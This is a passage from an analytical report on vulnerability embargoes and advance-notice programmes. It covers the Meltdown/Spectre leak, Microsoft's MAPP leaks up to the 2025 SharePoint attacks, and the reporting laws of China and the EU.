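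The exemption alone would have confirmed that the problem was in some manufacturers' hardware. The explanation also pointed to the type of flaw, which turned an attention hazard into an idea hazard. AMD's complaint about the slowdown was fair, but it could have privately asked the kernel developers to hold the exemption until the embargo ended. Its customers would have lost little, since few were running the new code yet.

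On 2 January The Register published *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018), which combined the AMD message, the Linux changes and earlier public research, including Fogh's failed attempt. By the next morning a researcher known as brainsmoke, who had not agreed to the embargo, had a working exploit and posted a screenshot. According to The Verge, he used the rumours as a guide. Google then brought publication forward to that afternoon.

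Williams defended his story by arguing that anyone able to exploit the flaw could probably have worked it out without him, which is only partly convincing. Fogh had the skill and the right idea in July but stopped at a negative result, with no way of knowing that success was possible, whereas brainsmoke knew there was something to find. The comparison is only suggestive, because they were different people and brainsmoke had presented related work in late December. A better defense is that most of the hints were public before Williams's article appeared.

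All these clues concerned the Linux change, which protects against Meltdown but not Spectre. Nobody outside the embargo appears to have worked out Spectre. But the companies had planned to announce the flaws together, so Spectre also became public when the secrecy around Meltdown failed. Google's Retpoline, an important defence against Spectre, was due to come out with the announcement but reached the public a day later. A notifier who puts several flaws under one embargo therefore risks losing secrecy for all of them when outsiders discover the one that is easiest to find.

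### Those who heard too late

Members of Congress asked why so many defenders had heard nothing. Leaders of a House committee wrote to seven technology companies on 24 January, and two senators wrote to twelve organisations in February. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018) lists five witnesses for a hearing on 11 July, none of them from Intel. A passage of the House letter quoted by CyberScoop raises "serious questions" about embargoes on vulnerabilities in general.

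According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, none of the seven companies told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, about the flaws before 3 January. Senator John Thune said in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* that only IBM, which was not one of the seven, reported contacting the US government earlier.

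Because nobody had warned CERT/CC in advance, its analysts had to write a public alert about an unfamiliar kind of flaw on the day they learned of it. The alert recommended replacing the processor, which was correct in principle but useless to someone responsible for thousands of machines. A few days later, they changed the advice to installing the patches. Will Dormann, one of the analysts, told The Verge that earlier notice would have let them publish something more accurate.

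In its letter, Intel defended telling only a small group of companies on the grounds that each could help build, test or install the mitigations. It argued that telling the operators of critical infrastructure would have raised the risk of a leak without producing fixes any sooner. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* gives another reason, that hackers had not yet exploited the flaws. This reason is weak because advance notice is most useful before attacks begin, and Kim conceded in testimony that Arm, at least, had no means of detecting whether anyone had used the flaws.

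Intel's early list also reportedly included Chinese companies, and PubKGroup names the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud provider Alibaba. Both met Intel's test, since Lenovo sells machines that needed the fix and Alibaba runs shared servers. But US officials were alarmed that foreign companies had heard before they did. Nextgov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs* reports that witnesses at the Senate hearing thought the companies had probably passed the information to Chinese officials, and PubKGroup calls this "a near certainty". Neither source gives evidence that it happened. If it did, the Chinese government had time to exploit the flaws or defend against them, while US agencies did not because they hadn't been told.

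Smaller cloud companies had commercial as well as technical reasons to be unhappy. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of one such company, Joyent, complained that others had had a six-month head start. Joyent's customers shared servers with strangers just as Amazon's did, so they faced the same danger, but their provider was less prepared. Customers who noticed the difference had a reason to move to a larger provider.

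The BSD projects, which make free operating systems descended from Unix, fared little better. The anonymous blogger had searched FreeBSD's public code on 1 January and found no equivalent of the Linux change. FreeBSD's developers said they had learned of the flaws in late December, and Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, called the process selective disclosure because only the largest companies received early notice. OpenBSD's record may have counted against it. Earlier in 2017 it had released its fix for KRACK, a flaw in Wi-Fi security, well before the agreed date, with the finder's reluctant consent. In his testimony, Manion mentions KRACK when discussing vendors whom coordinators tell late for fear of early publication, and says such fears may have played a part with Meltdown and Spectre.

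### Too wide or too narrow?

One reading of these events is that too many people had to keep the secret for too long. The embargo was meant to last 222 days. At the lower of the two invented rediscovery rates used earlier, 0.002 a day, outsiders would have a 36% chance of finding a flaw in that time even if no recipient leaked. The Graz researchers actually found it more than a month before the embargo was due to end. Manion told senators that public information had started to appear in November and that, in his experience, a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of this size.

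The length of the embargo seems to have been a problem, but there is little sign that the number of recipients was. The clues that The Verge traces came from people who had to be told. Linux developers had to change the kernel, Amazon had to restart its servers, and AMD was one of the three companies that Horn told on the first day. A much shorter list would still have included all of them. There may have been private leaks that journalists never reported, but the public clues are enough to explain how the embargo broke.

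The embargo may instead have included too few people to protect users, and the trouble with the patches gives this reading some support. Manion's testimony lists updates that stopped some AMD computers from starting, made Intel systems unstable and, on older versions of Windows, accidentally let any user take complete control of the machine. Secrecy does not explain all of these failures, because Intel had seven months to work on its microcode and the problem was hard. Antivirus software is a clearer example of the harm secrecy caused. Its makers were unprepared for the changes to Windows, and some of their products blocked the patches. They could have prepared if Microsoft had told them only that Windows would soon manage memory differently, although that would have been another hint about the flaws.

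Manion thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks. He knew of no leaks by the US government's response teams, and of only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified, across tens of thousands of cases in 30 years. He was relying on his own recollection, and he worked for a body that the companies had left out. However, Intel claimed in its letter that telling more organisations would have been riskier, and it gave no record of past leaks to support this.

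The two readings are easier to reconcile if recipients don't all join at the same time. Suppose Intel had told 20 more organisations, such as CERT/CC, smaller cloud providers and antivirus companies. At the invented rate used earlier, one leak per recipient every 5,000 days, telling them on 1 June would have created a 58% chance of at least one leak before 3 January. Telling them on 29 November, along with the computer makers, would have cut that to 13% and still given them five weeks to prepare. The true rates are unknown, and 13% may be more than some companies would accept. Even so, Intel's argument against telling infrastructure operators is much stronger for June than for the end of November.

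Five weeks would also have been safer than the few days that some recipients were supposed to get. Microsoft has a programme that tells approved governments about flaws five days before disclosure, but the Meltdown embargo broke six days early, so that notice would have come too late. Intel's planned briefings failed in the same way. When an embargo breaks early, the people scheduled to be told last are the most likely to get no warning.

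The harm done by losing six days is hard to judge. Intel told Congress that significant mitigations were already in place. House members acknowledged in their letter, quoted in AppleInsider's *Congress questions Apple, others over decision to keep Meltdown and Spectre details*, that the change of date did not seem to have affected the response much. Katie Moussouris, who helped write Microsoft's disclosure rules, told The Verge that it was "probably the best that could have been done". If the secret had been kept until 9 January, outsiders like Joyent would still have been surprised, but more of the patches would have been finished.

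### What changed afterwards

Arm changed its practice within months. When researchers found another variant of the flaws in 2018, Arm sent its chief architect to Washington to brief the Department of Homeland Security before disclosure. It also told the affected partners that use its finished designs about a month ahead. They had learned of the earlier variants only in January, the month of disclosure.

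A company that sells worldwide can't easily warn one government and not another, and vendors gave this as a reason for warning none. Manion did not think a single global coordinator could handle every such case. He suggested a more formal network of national response teams that would all agree to follow the same embargo rules, but admitted that government involvement might deter vendors.

The Linux developers, whose public work had given the secret away, made a more thorough change. Dubois (2018), in *Anatomy of a Security Flaw Announcement*, reported early criticism of the companies' conduct from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer. He later complained that Intel had kept the Linux distributors apart, so that they could not compare their work. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* now sets out a separate process for flaws like these, in which:

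- Developers discuss each case on its own encrypted mailing list and keep the code in a private repository until the embargo ends, so the public no longer sees a rushed change taking shape.
- The company reporting the flaw should list everyone else it has told or ought to tell. Kernel developers can then ask for particular experts from those companies, and the company has five working days to object to anyone from outside them.
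- Developers sign no non-disclosure agreements, but anyone who breaks the embargo loses access to that case and to future ones.
- The embargo should last only as long as the technical work requires. The document specifically rules out extending it to suit a conference.

AMD's contact person for this process is Tom Lendacky, who wrote the message of 26 December.

These rules deal well with the way Meltdown became public early. But they cannot shorten an embargo when the fixes take a long time to engineer, and Project Zero still makes exceptions to its disclosure deadlines for hardware flaws like Meltdown.

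The process does almost nothing for the defenders who were left out, because it brings in only people who can write or test the fix. Everyone else gets the fix on the day of release. Enough people misunderstood this that Cook, in *Documentation*, later proposed wording to clarify that the list coordinates fixes and does not give advance notice. A small cloud provider with no kernel developers would learn about a future flaw like Meltdown from the public announcement, unless the chip maker told it separately.

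## Microsoft's advance notices to security companies and the SharePoint attacks of 2025

Since 2008, Microsoft has run a programme for companies that can't repair its software but can block attacks on it, a group that the Linux process leaves out. Members use Microsoft's advance notices to prepare rules for antivirus software and for intrusion prevention systems, which inspect network traffic and stop whatever looks dangerous.

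The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) started with the October 2008 updates, as Reavey (2008) announced in *Black Hat Follow Up*. Microsoft created it in response to patch diffing. Van Horenbeeck (2012), in *Inside the MAPP program*, explains that security companies were racing attackers to find the flaw behind each update, and usually released protections hours or days after it. With details from Microsoft, they could have protections ready the day an update came out, which also helped customers who test updates before installing them.

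People saw the risk from the start. The journalist Ryan Naraine argued about it with Reavey at the 2008 Black Hat conference. He wrote that year that a "rogue employee" with access to such information was "a scary thought", and he quotes the remark in his newsletter, Security Conversations.

### What members get, and when

Under Microsoft's rules as of July 2026, a member must sell security products that actively protect Microsoft's customers. A product that detects attacks without blocking them doesn't qualify. The member must write its own protections and must not sell attack tools, including those that companies buy to test their own defences. It must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe and declare any obligation to report vulnerabilities to third parties. After each monthly update, it must send Microsoft a report on the guidance within 10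 days, and another within 30 days on the protections it shipped.

In 2012, a member received a detailed write-up of each flaw, instructions for recognising input that would trigger it, and signs of an attack to look for. It also received a proof-of-concept file that triggered the flaw without doing damage itself, so that the member could test its detection rules. These materials were close to what an upstream maintainer gets. Microsoft now says it provides proof-of-concept code only occasionally.

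The programme has four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the monthly update | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies with a legal duty to report flaws, which get general information only |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data |
| Validate | By invitation, no fixed time given | Highly trusted members that test Microsoft's guidance |

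Microsoft's table starts all new members in Entry, but the text below it starts those without a reporting duty in Entry+. The six-hour tier appears to be recent. In 2021, TechCentral described three tiers and 81 members, some of which got notice weeks ahead. In 2025, The Wire China reported around 100 members, with 24 hours' notice for most and up to two weeks for a small, vetted group.

Short notice makes any single leak less dangerous, but the programme creates a new chance of a leak every month. At the hypothetical leak rate used earlier, 100 members with one day's notice a month would together produce about one leak every four years.

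### Why a protective rule is also a notice

Van Horenbeeck wrote in 2012 that members could not release their protections before the update. This restriction makes sense because a protective rule can reveal the flaw.

A security company's rule for Larch partly describes the flaw, and an attacker can get the rule by becoming a customer. The company can disguise or encrypt it, but the customer's machine has to apply it, so the information is still there in some form. Even someone who can't read the rule may notice that a new one for Larch has arrived, which is an attention hazard.

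More accurate detection rules tend to reveal more about the flaw. Before MAPP, a company could write a separate rule for each malicious file it received. Attackers learn little from such a rule, since they made the file, but the rule may miss the next file. With Microsoft's details, a company can test for the condition that triggers the flaw and block attacks nobody has seen yet, but someone who reads that rule learns the condition too. A vaguer rule would reveal less but would also block harmless files, and customers won't keep a product that interrupts their work.

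Releasing the rule together with the patch largely solves this problem, because by then attackers can study the patch anyway. But customers then get no protection before the update, even if attacks have begun. A company that filters traffic on its own servers can instead keep the rule there, where outsiders can try to find out what it blocks but can't read it.

### The Remote Desktop leak of 2012

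On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature that lets someone control a computer remotely. Two days later, it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash machines. Reuters reported that the code had appeared on a Chinese hacking website, and that the researcher who found the flaw thought the code had most likely leaked from one of the more than 70 companies that Microsoft had notified in advance.

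Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) confirmed in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match what the company had shared with MAPP members. The researcher who found the flaw had originally given his work to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. The Initiative denied leaking it. According to SecurityWeek, the code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used.

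In May 2012, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that one member, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it. The statement doesn't name a product, but Microsoft's March post ties the suspected leak to Remote Desktop. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reports that Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPTech or what the company had done. Someone at DPTech may have passed the file on deliberately or handled it carelessly.

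Publication of the code probably did only modest damage, because the patch was already out and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take control of a machine. But the published code saved attackers some of the work of turning the patch into a usable attack, and some of them may have had it before it became public.

The 2012 leak is the only MAPP leak for which Microsoft has publicly blamed a member, but there may have been others. Investigators could recognise the 2012 code because it was copied from Microsoft's file. If a member had described the flaw from the write-up to an attacker, who then wrote new code, investigators would have had no marker to find.

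### The Exchange attacks of 2021

The next public suspicion concerned Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a researcher at the security firm DEVCORE made the earliest known report of the flaws to Microsoft on 5 January 2021. Attackers were using the flaws that month. Microsoft told some MAPP members about them in February. SecurityWeek's sources say the notice went out on 23 February and included proof-of-concept code, while a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral says Microsoft told the top tier around 18 February.

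Attacks then increased sharply. DomainTools cites several organisations that saw widespread scanning for Exchange servers on 27 and 28 February. Microsoft brought its patches forward by a week, to 2 March. By TechCentral's count, attackers compromised more than 60,000 email systems. Microsoft blamed Hafnium, which it describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The MAPP notice can't explain the January attacks, which came weeks before it, but it could explain the late-February wave. DEVCORE concluded that the exploit in use was the same one it had reported to Microsoft. If the match was close, copying is more likely than rediscovery. DEVCORE looked for a problem on its own side and found none. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft told reporters that it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company. Neither answer is strong evidence, because each company was investigating itself.

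The earlier attackers may have found the flaws independently. DomainTools mentions reports of exploitation as far back as November 2020. If those reports are right, someone found the flaws before DEVCORE did in December.

TechCentral's sources said Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies. Four members told TechCentral that they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity. Microsoft hasn't publicly named a culprit. The company considered changing the top tier, sharing less with companies close to certain governments, and planting watermarks in the code it sent out. People familiar with the review thought it was unlikely to remove any Chinese members.

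### SharePoint in 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing and managing documents. The attacks of July 2025 affected only organisations that ran it on their own servers. Dinh Ho Anh Khoa of the Vietnamese company Viettel had revealed the flaws at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and won $100,000 for demonstrating them.

The notice dates in the timeline come from Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, as Babu reports in *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*. The other dates come mainly from Microsoft and from KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025).

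| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Khoa demonstrates the flaws in Berlin |
| 24 June | First reported notice to MAPP members |
| 3 July | Second reported notice |
| 7 July | Third reported notice; earliest exploitation attempts that Microsoft has identified |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch that only partly works |
| 18 July | The security company Eye Security sees large-scale exploitation |
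| 19 July | Microsoft publishes guidance on the attacks |
| 20–21 July | Microsoft releases emergency fixes for all supported versions |
| 25 July | Bloomberg reports that Microsoft is investigating a possible MAPP leak |
| 20 August | Microsoft announces limits on some members' access |

Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups. It describes two of them, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as Chinese state actors, and believes with moderate confidence that the third, Storm-2603, is also based in China. Storm-2603 began using the flaws to install ransomware on 18 July. Attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025).

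### Did a member leak the flaws?

Childs told Reuters that "the likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used the information to create the exploits. He also thought it reasonable to speculate that this member was a company in China, since many of the attempted attacks came from there. His own organisation had known about the flaws since May, so he had some interest in how the attackers learned of them.

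The attempts of 7 July and the large wave that Eye Security noticed on 18 July were separate events, though much of the discussion treats them as one. The attempts targeted the original flaws, one day before any patch existed. The later wave used a variant that got around the patch. The Wire China describes a "massive global campaign" on 7 July, but Microsoft reports only attempts from that date.

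Attackers who studied the faulty patch could have launched the later wave of attacks. They had ten days, and many attackers can develop an exploit from a patch faster than that. Reuters' *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it* quotes Trend Micro, the Initiative's parent company, saying that patches "will occasionally fail" and that this had happened with SharePoint before. A leak may therefore account for only a small share of the 400 breaches, though anyone who already had the original exploit would have had a head start on finding the variant.

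The attackers can't have used the patch to prepare the attempts on 7 July, because Microsoft hadn't released it yet. The three reported notices came 14 days, 5 days and 1 day before the update. These closely match the lead times of MAPP's tiers, so Microsoft was probably telling a different group each time. If so, a leak from the 24-hour tier would require a member to have received the details and passed them on, and an attacker to have used them, all on 7 July. A proof of concept makes that possible, but a leak from a company that was told on 24 June or 3 July is more plausible.

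#### Rediscovery

Someone else could have found the same flaws. The contest was an attention hazard that made this more likely, because it showed publicly that SharePoint had a weakness worth $100,000.

The timing is weak evidence against rediscovery. If attackers had found the flaws themselves and begun on a random day in the roughly 53 days between the contest and the patch, they would have had about a one-in-four chance of starting after the first MAPP notice. Attackers using a leaked notice could only have started after it, so the timing favours a MAPP leak by about four to one, before any other evidence is considered. That ratio may be too high, because 7 July is only the earliest date Microsoft has found for the attacks. If they began unnoticed before 24 June, the argument from timing would fail.

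Experts quoted by The Wire China also saw the simultaneous attacks by several groups as a sign of a leak. The timing suggests that the groups had a common source, but that source could have been one group that found the flaws and shared them with the others.

#### A leak from somewhere else

Khoa, the contest's organisers and Microsoft's own engineers all had the details before MAPP members did. ProPublica found that a Microsoft team in China had maintained SharePoint for years, and it saw screenshots showing that team members had recently been fixing bugs in the version that attackers targeted. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team and that managers reviewed its code. ProPublica reported no evidence that the team had any role in the attacks.

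The timing of the attacks does little to distinguish this explanation from a MAPP leak. Engineers would have been finishing the fix during the same two weeks that MAPP members were hearing about it, so a leak from either group could have led to attacks in early July.

A leak seems more likely than a coincidence, and MAPP is a plausible source because so many companies received the details. But nobody has published evidence of a particular message, file or person passing information to the attackers.

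#### What Microsoft has confirmed

Microsoft has confirmed that its July patch was incomplete, that it traced exploitation attempts back to 7 July, and that it later restricted some members' access. It hasn't confirmed a leak. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025), which first reported the inquiry, relied on unnamed sources. A month later, Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that the company refused to give the status of its investigation or name the companies it had restricted. Beijing has denied involvement in the attacks.

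### The restriction of August 2025

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to companies in its advance-notice program if their countries, such as China, require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. It announced the change on 20 August. According to Claims Journal, Microsoft would instead send these companies "a more general written description" when it released the patches. It had previously notified them at least 24 hours before release.

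The July 2026 rules are slightly less strict. Microsoft still doesn't give these members proof-of-concept code, but it gives them general information six hours before the update. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. It may have relaxed the restriction, or its spokesman may have described it imprecisely.

The six hours matter because a description that arrives with the patch adds little to what an attacker could learn from the patch itself, while an earlier one reveals a flaw before a fix is available. In the experiments with AI agents, the agents could exploit some flaws from a description alone, although those flaws were in open-source software and the descriptions may have been more specific than Microsoft's.

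China's rule gives companies 48 hours to report a flaw. A member told 24 hours before the update could wait until the patch was public and still meet the deadline, but one with five days' or two weeks' notice would have to report before the patch came out. The legal duty is therefore a strong reason to keep companies subject to the rule out of the upper tiers. It is a weaker reason to cut 24 hours' notice to six, and the stronger one is the fear that a company would tell officials sooner than the law requires.

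Security companies in China are at a disadvantage because a company without a proof of concept has to build its own before it can test a rule properly. Van Horenbeeck said that companies without MAPP's data often had to guess which inputs would trigger a flaw. Customers of the companies in China will probably get later or less accurate protection, even though they run the same Microsoft software as customers elsewhere.

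### Should Chinese companies be members at all?

The Wire China counted 19 Chinese members of Microsoft's advance-notice program in 2025. Twelve were official "technical support units" for a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, which is also China's foreign intelligence service. Ten of those twelve were in the top category, which requires at least 20 submissions a year. Their status shows that the companies regularly send the ministry flaws, but not that any of them passed on information from Microsoft.

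The Chinese companies may have to comply if officials ask. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, said that Chinese members clearly have to respond to their government's incentives, and called the restriction a "fantastic change". *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, also supports a hard line, citing China's routine use of flaws in Microsoft's products. Its title overstates the restriction, since Chinese companies still get notices.

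Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, noted suspicions about MAPP went back years and thought public attention to Chinese hacking had probably pressured Microsoft to act. If he is right, the restriction is weak evidence that the company had found a leak.

People who would keep Chinese members argue that the programme exists to protect Microsoft's customers, many of whom are in China and use Chinese security products. Microsoft also named two Chinese members, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, among its top three contributors in 2019, although it removed Qihoo from the programme a year later because of US export controls. Adam Kozy, founder of the consultancy SinaCyber, thinks Chinese partners give the United States more visibility into what China can do, but complained that there had been little oversight of which partners behaved responsibly. Mei Danowski, who writes about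 China's security industry, said Microsoft could reasonably choose two of the oldest companies if they weren't on a sanctions list.

Microsoft also has a commercial motive. China accounted for about 2% of its sales in early 2020, or $2.9 billion a year by TechCentral's figures. This is a reason to be a little sceptical when the company explains its membership policy purely in terms of security.

The restriction gives both sides most of what they want. Microsoft requires all members to share data on the protections they ship, so it should still learn from the Chinese companies while giving them much less that an attacker could use. Expelling them would add some security, but six hours' notice with general information is much less useful to an attacker than two weeks' notice with a working proof of concept.

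The rule is weak because it depends on a member's legal duties. A former member told TechCentral's reporter that many companies in the programme presumably have at least informal ties to their own countries' security services, which a declaration about reporting laws would not reveal. DPTech broke its agreement nine years before China's reporting rule existed.

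## Laws that require early reports to governments in China and the European Union

When a laboratory reports a flaw to a company, the law may require that company to tell a government the laboratory did not choose to inform. An embargo can't prevent this, because a private promise of secrecy doesn't override a statute. In 2025, Microsoft responded to China's reporting law by giving some security companies less notice. A laboratory can't do the same when the company that must report the flaw also has to fix it.

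### China's 2021 rules

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network hardware and software took effect on 1 September 2021. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must check it immediately and report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. If the flaw is in a component, the company must also tell the component's supplier. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or whose violation has severe consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $8,000 to $77,000 at the time).

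Whether network operators must also report flaws is less clear. Duan and Xie say that operators must verify and repair flaws, but list no duty to report them. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the two-day deadline also covers operators. The difference matters because Chinese law counts anyone who owns or manages a network, or provides services over one, as an operator.

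The rules encourage, but do not require, people who find flaws in other companies' products to report them to the government. One of the databases that accept these reports belongs to the Ministry of State Security. Professional researchers must not publish a flaw before the supplier has dealt with it, unless they first assess the case with the supplier and report it to two ministries. They also must not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier.

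That restriction rules out most staged notification across China's border. A researcher in Shanghai who found the flaw in Larch could report it to a maintainer abroad, but couldn't warn a foreign hosting provider or security company until the flaw was public.

### Where the reports go next

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, used Chinese regulations, charters and membership lists to trace what happens to a report. The rules require the industry ministry to share it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC's own database passes vulnerability data to partner organisations, which are supposed to use it in security services. These partners include:

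- the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau
- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that has been linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem
- a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that works on both attack and defence.

The documents therefore support the claim that state security can see flaws reported under the 2021 rules. Claims about what its officers do with those flaws rest largely on inference. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent" if they didn't use this access. They also cite a 2022 report in which Microsoft found that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the reporting rules a likely cause. They concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Better detection could also produce such an increase.

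Some evidence predates the 2021 rules. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future concluded from publication delays in the state security ministry's vulnerability database that the ministry had probably passed serious flaws to its hackers before disclosing them. The Wire China adds that executives at i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed in leaked chats whether they could get details of a flaw from the police ministry. The chats suggest that contractors saw the police ministry as a possible source, but they don't show that i-Soon received anything. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by a US congressional commission, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. This may well be true, but the public evidence is not strong enough to state it as fact.

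Cary and Del Rosso also could not see inside the industry ministry's platform, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number, so they could not tell which users may read which reports. If security companies can read all of the reports, they could write detection rules before a patch exists, as members of Microsoft's programme do, and the platform could help defenders considerably. Cary was more critical in an interview with The World (2024), where he compared the system to making all American companies and researchers report flaws to the government's cybersecurity agency, then telling the CIA and the NSA to work with that agency on the database.

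The rules may also have kept information from the people who write fixes. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry was not passing reports to the affected vendors, because the database should have published the flaws once the vendors released patches. They also know of at least one foreign company that reported flaws in its own products to the ministry, received no reports from it and saw fewer reports from China overall. This is only one company's experience, but it is consistent with the drop in published flaws.

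### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j flaw less than three months after the rules took effect. On 24 November 2021 he emailed a description and a proof of concept to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, reports that Apache thought an embargo was impractical for such widely used software and prepared the fix in public.

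On 9 December, a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured image of an exploit. The post analysed a test version of Apache's fix, so the board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from that version, but it couldn't confirm this. Apache released the finished fix the next day.

The industry ministry also heard about the flaw on 9 December, from a third party, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Alibaba called the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after the engineer emailed Apache. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. The reported reason was that Alibaba Cloud had failed to report and address the flaw promptly, according to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with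 Alibaba Cloud* (2021).

It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rules. Shen, in *Apache Log4j bug*, notes that the rules only encourage companies to report flaws in other people's software, and Log4j belonged to Apache. The review board said Alibaba still had to report the flaw if any of its own products contained Log4j, in which case it was 17 days late. Cary and Del Rosso inferred from the punishment that companies must report flaws in other people's code too. But suspension from a partnership isn't among the penalties for suppliers that Duan and Xie list, which is weak evidence against that reading. The ministry may have been enforcing what it expected of a partner rather than what the law required.

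Neither Alibaba Cloud nor the Chinese government has clarified this. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was and had not shared the information in time, and promised to improve compliance. When the review board asked about a sanction, a Chinese diplomat read a statement from the ministry that called Alibaba's discovery and its report to the software's provider "worthy of recognition". He would not answer further questions.

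The board worried that a punishment would discourage researchers from reporting to maintainers first. It also feared that the two-day rule would give the Chinese government time to exploit unpatched flaws. But CyberScoop reports that the board found no sign that the rules had led to early exploitation of Log4j. The ministry didn't get an early report about Log4j, so the case gives little evidence of how it would treat one.

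### The European reporting duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Manufacturers must report a flaw in their product only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. They must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security, such as an attacker planting malicious code in its updates. The duty began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the rest of the Act applies in full. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page describes three reports, and the Act sets out what each should contain:

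- Within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, the manufacturer sends an early warning. This can be very brief, but should name the member states where the manufacturer knows the product is on sale.
- Within 72 hours, it sends a notification describing the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, along with any measures that users can take. It can also say how sensitive it considers the information.
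- Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, it sends a final report with a description of the flaw, its severity and its impact. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to send each report at the same time to one member state's computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards the report without delay to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

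In exceptional circumstances, the national team can hold a report back for as long as strictly necessary, particularly if the manufacturer asks. An ongoing coordinated disclosure can justify this. In still rarer cases, ENISA also gets only an outline at first. For this, the manufacturer has to indicate that attackers have exploited the flaw in just one member state, that sharing the details would harm that state's essential interests, or that circulating them would create an imminent high risk. A further regulation, described in cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, sets conditions for these delays.

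Official guidance from July 2026 confirms that the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Manufacturers needn't search their old products for exploited flaws, but a customer's complaint or a news report can start the 24-hour reporting period. It is less clear when stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source projects, must begin reporting. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists them among those that must report, but its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says they will use the platform "once applicable", which suggests a later start.

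Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that the platform was live. It has been in use for less than three months, which is too short to show whether it can keep reports secret.

### The campaign against the duty

Security experts had tried to stop this part of the Act while it was still a draft. The European Commission's *Article 11* (2022), the original proposal, would have required manufacturers to send ENISA details of an exploited flaw within 24 hours. In June 2023, EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023) objected that manufacturers were unlikely to have a fix by then, so dozens of government agencies could hold live databases of unfixed flaws.

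According to the digital-rights group EFF, 56 experts from organisations including Google and Trend Micro signed a second open letter in October. EFF feared that governments would add reported flaws to their offensive arsenals. In the letter, which the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter urging reconsideration of the vulnerability disclosure requirements* reproduces, the experts called the draft provisions counterproductive. They wanted manufacturers to report flaws only after a remedy was public, and a ban on agencies using the reports for intelligence or attacks.

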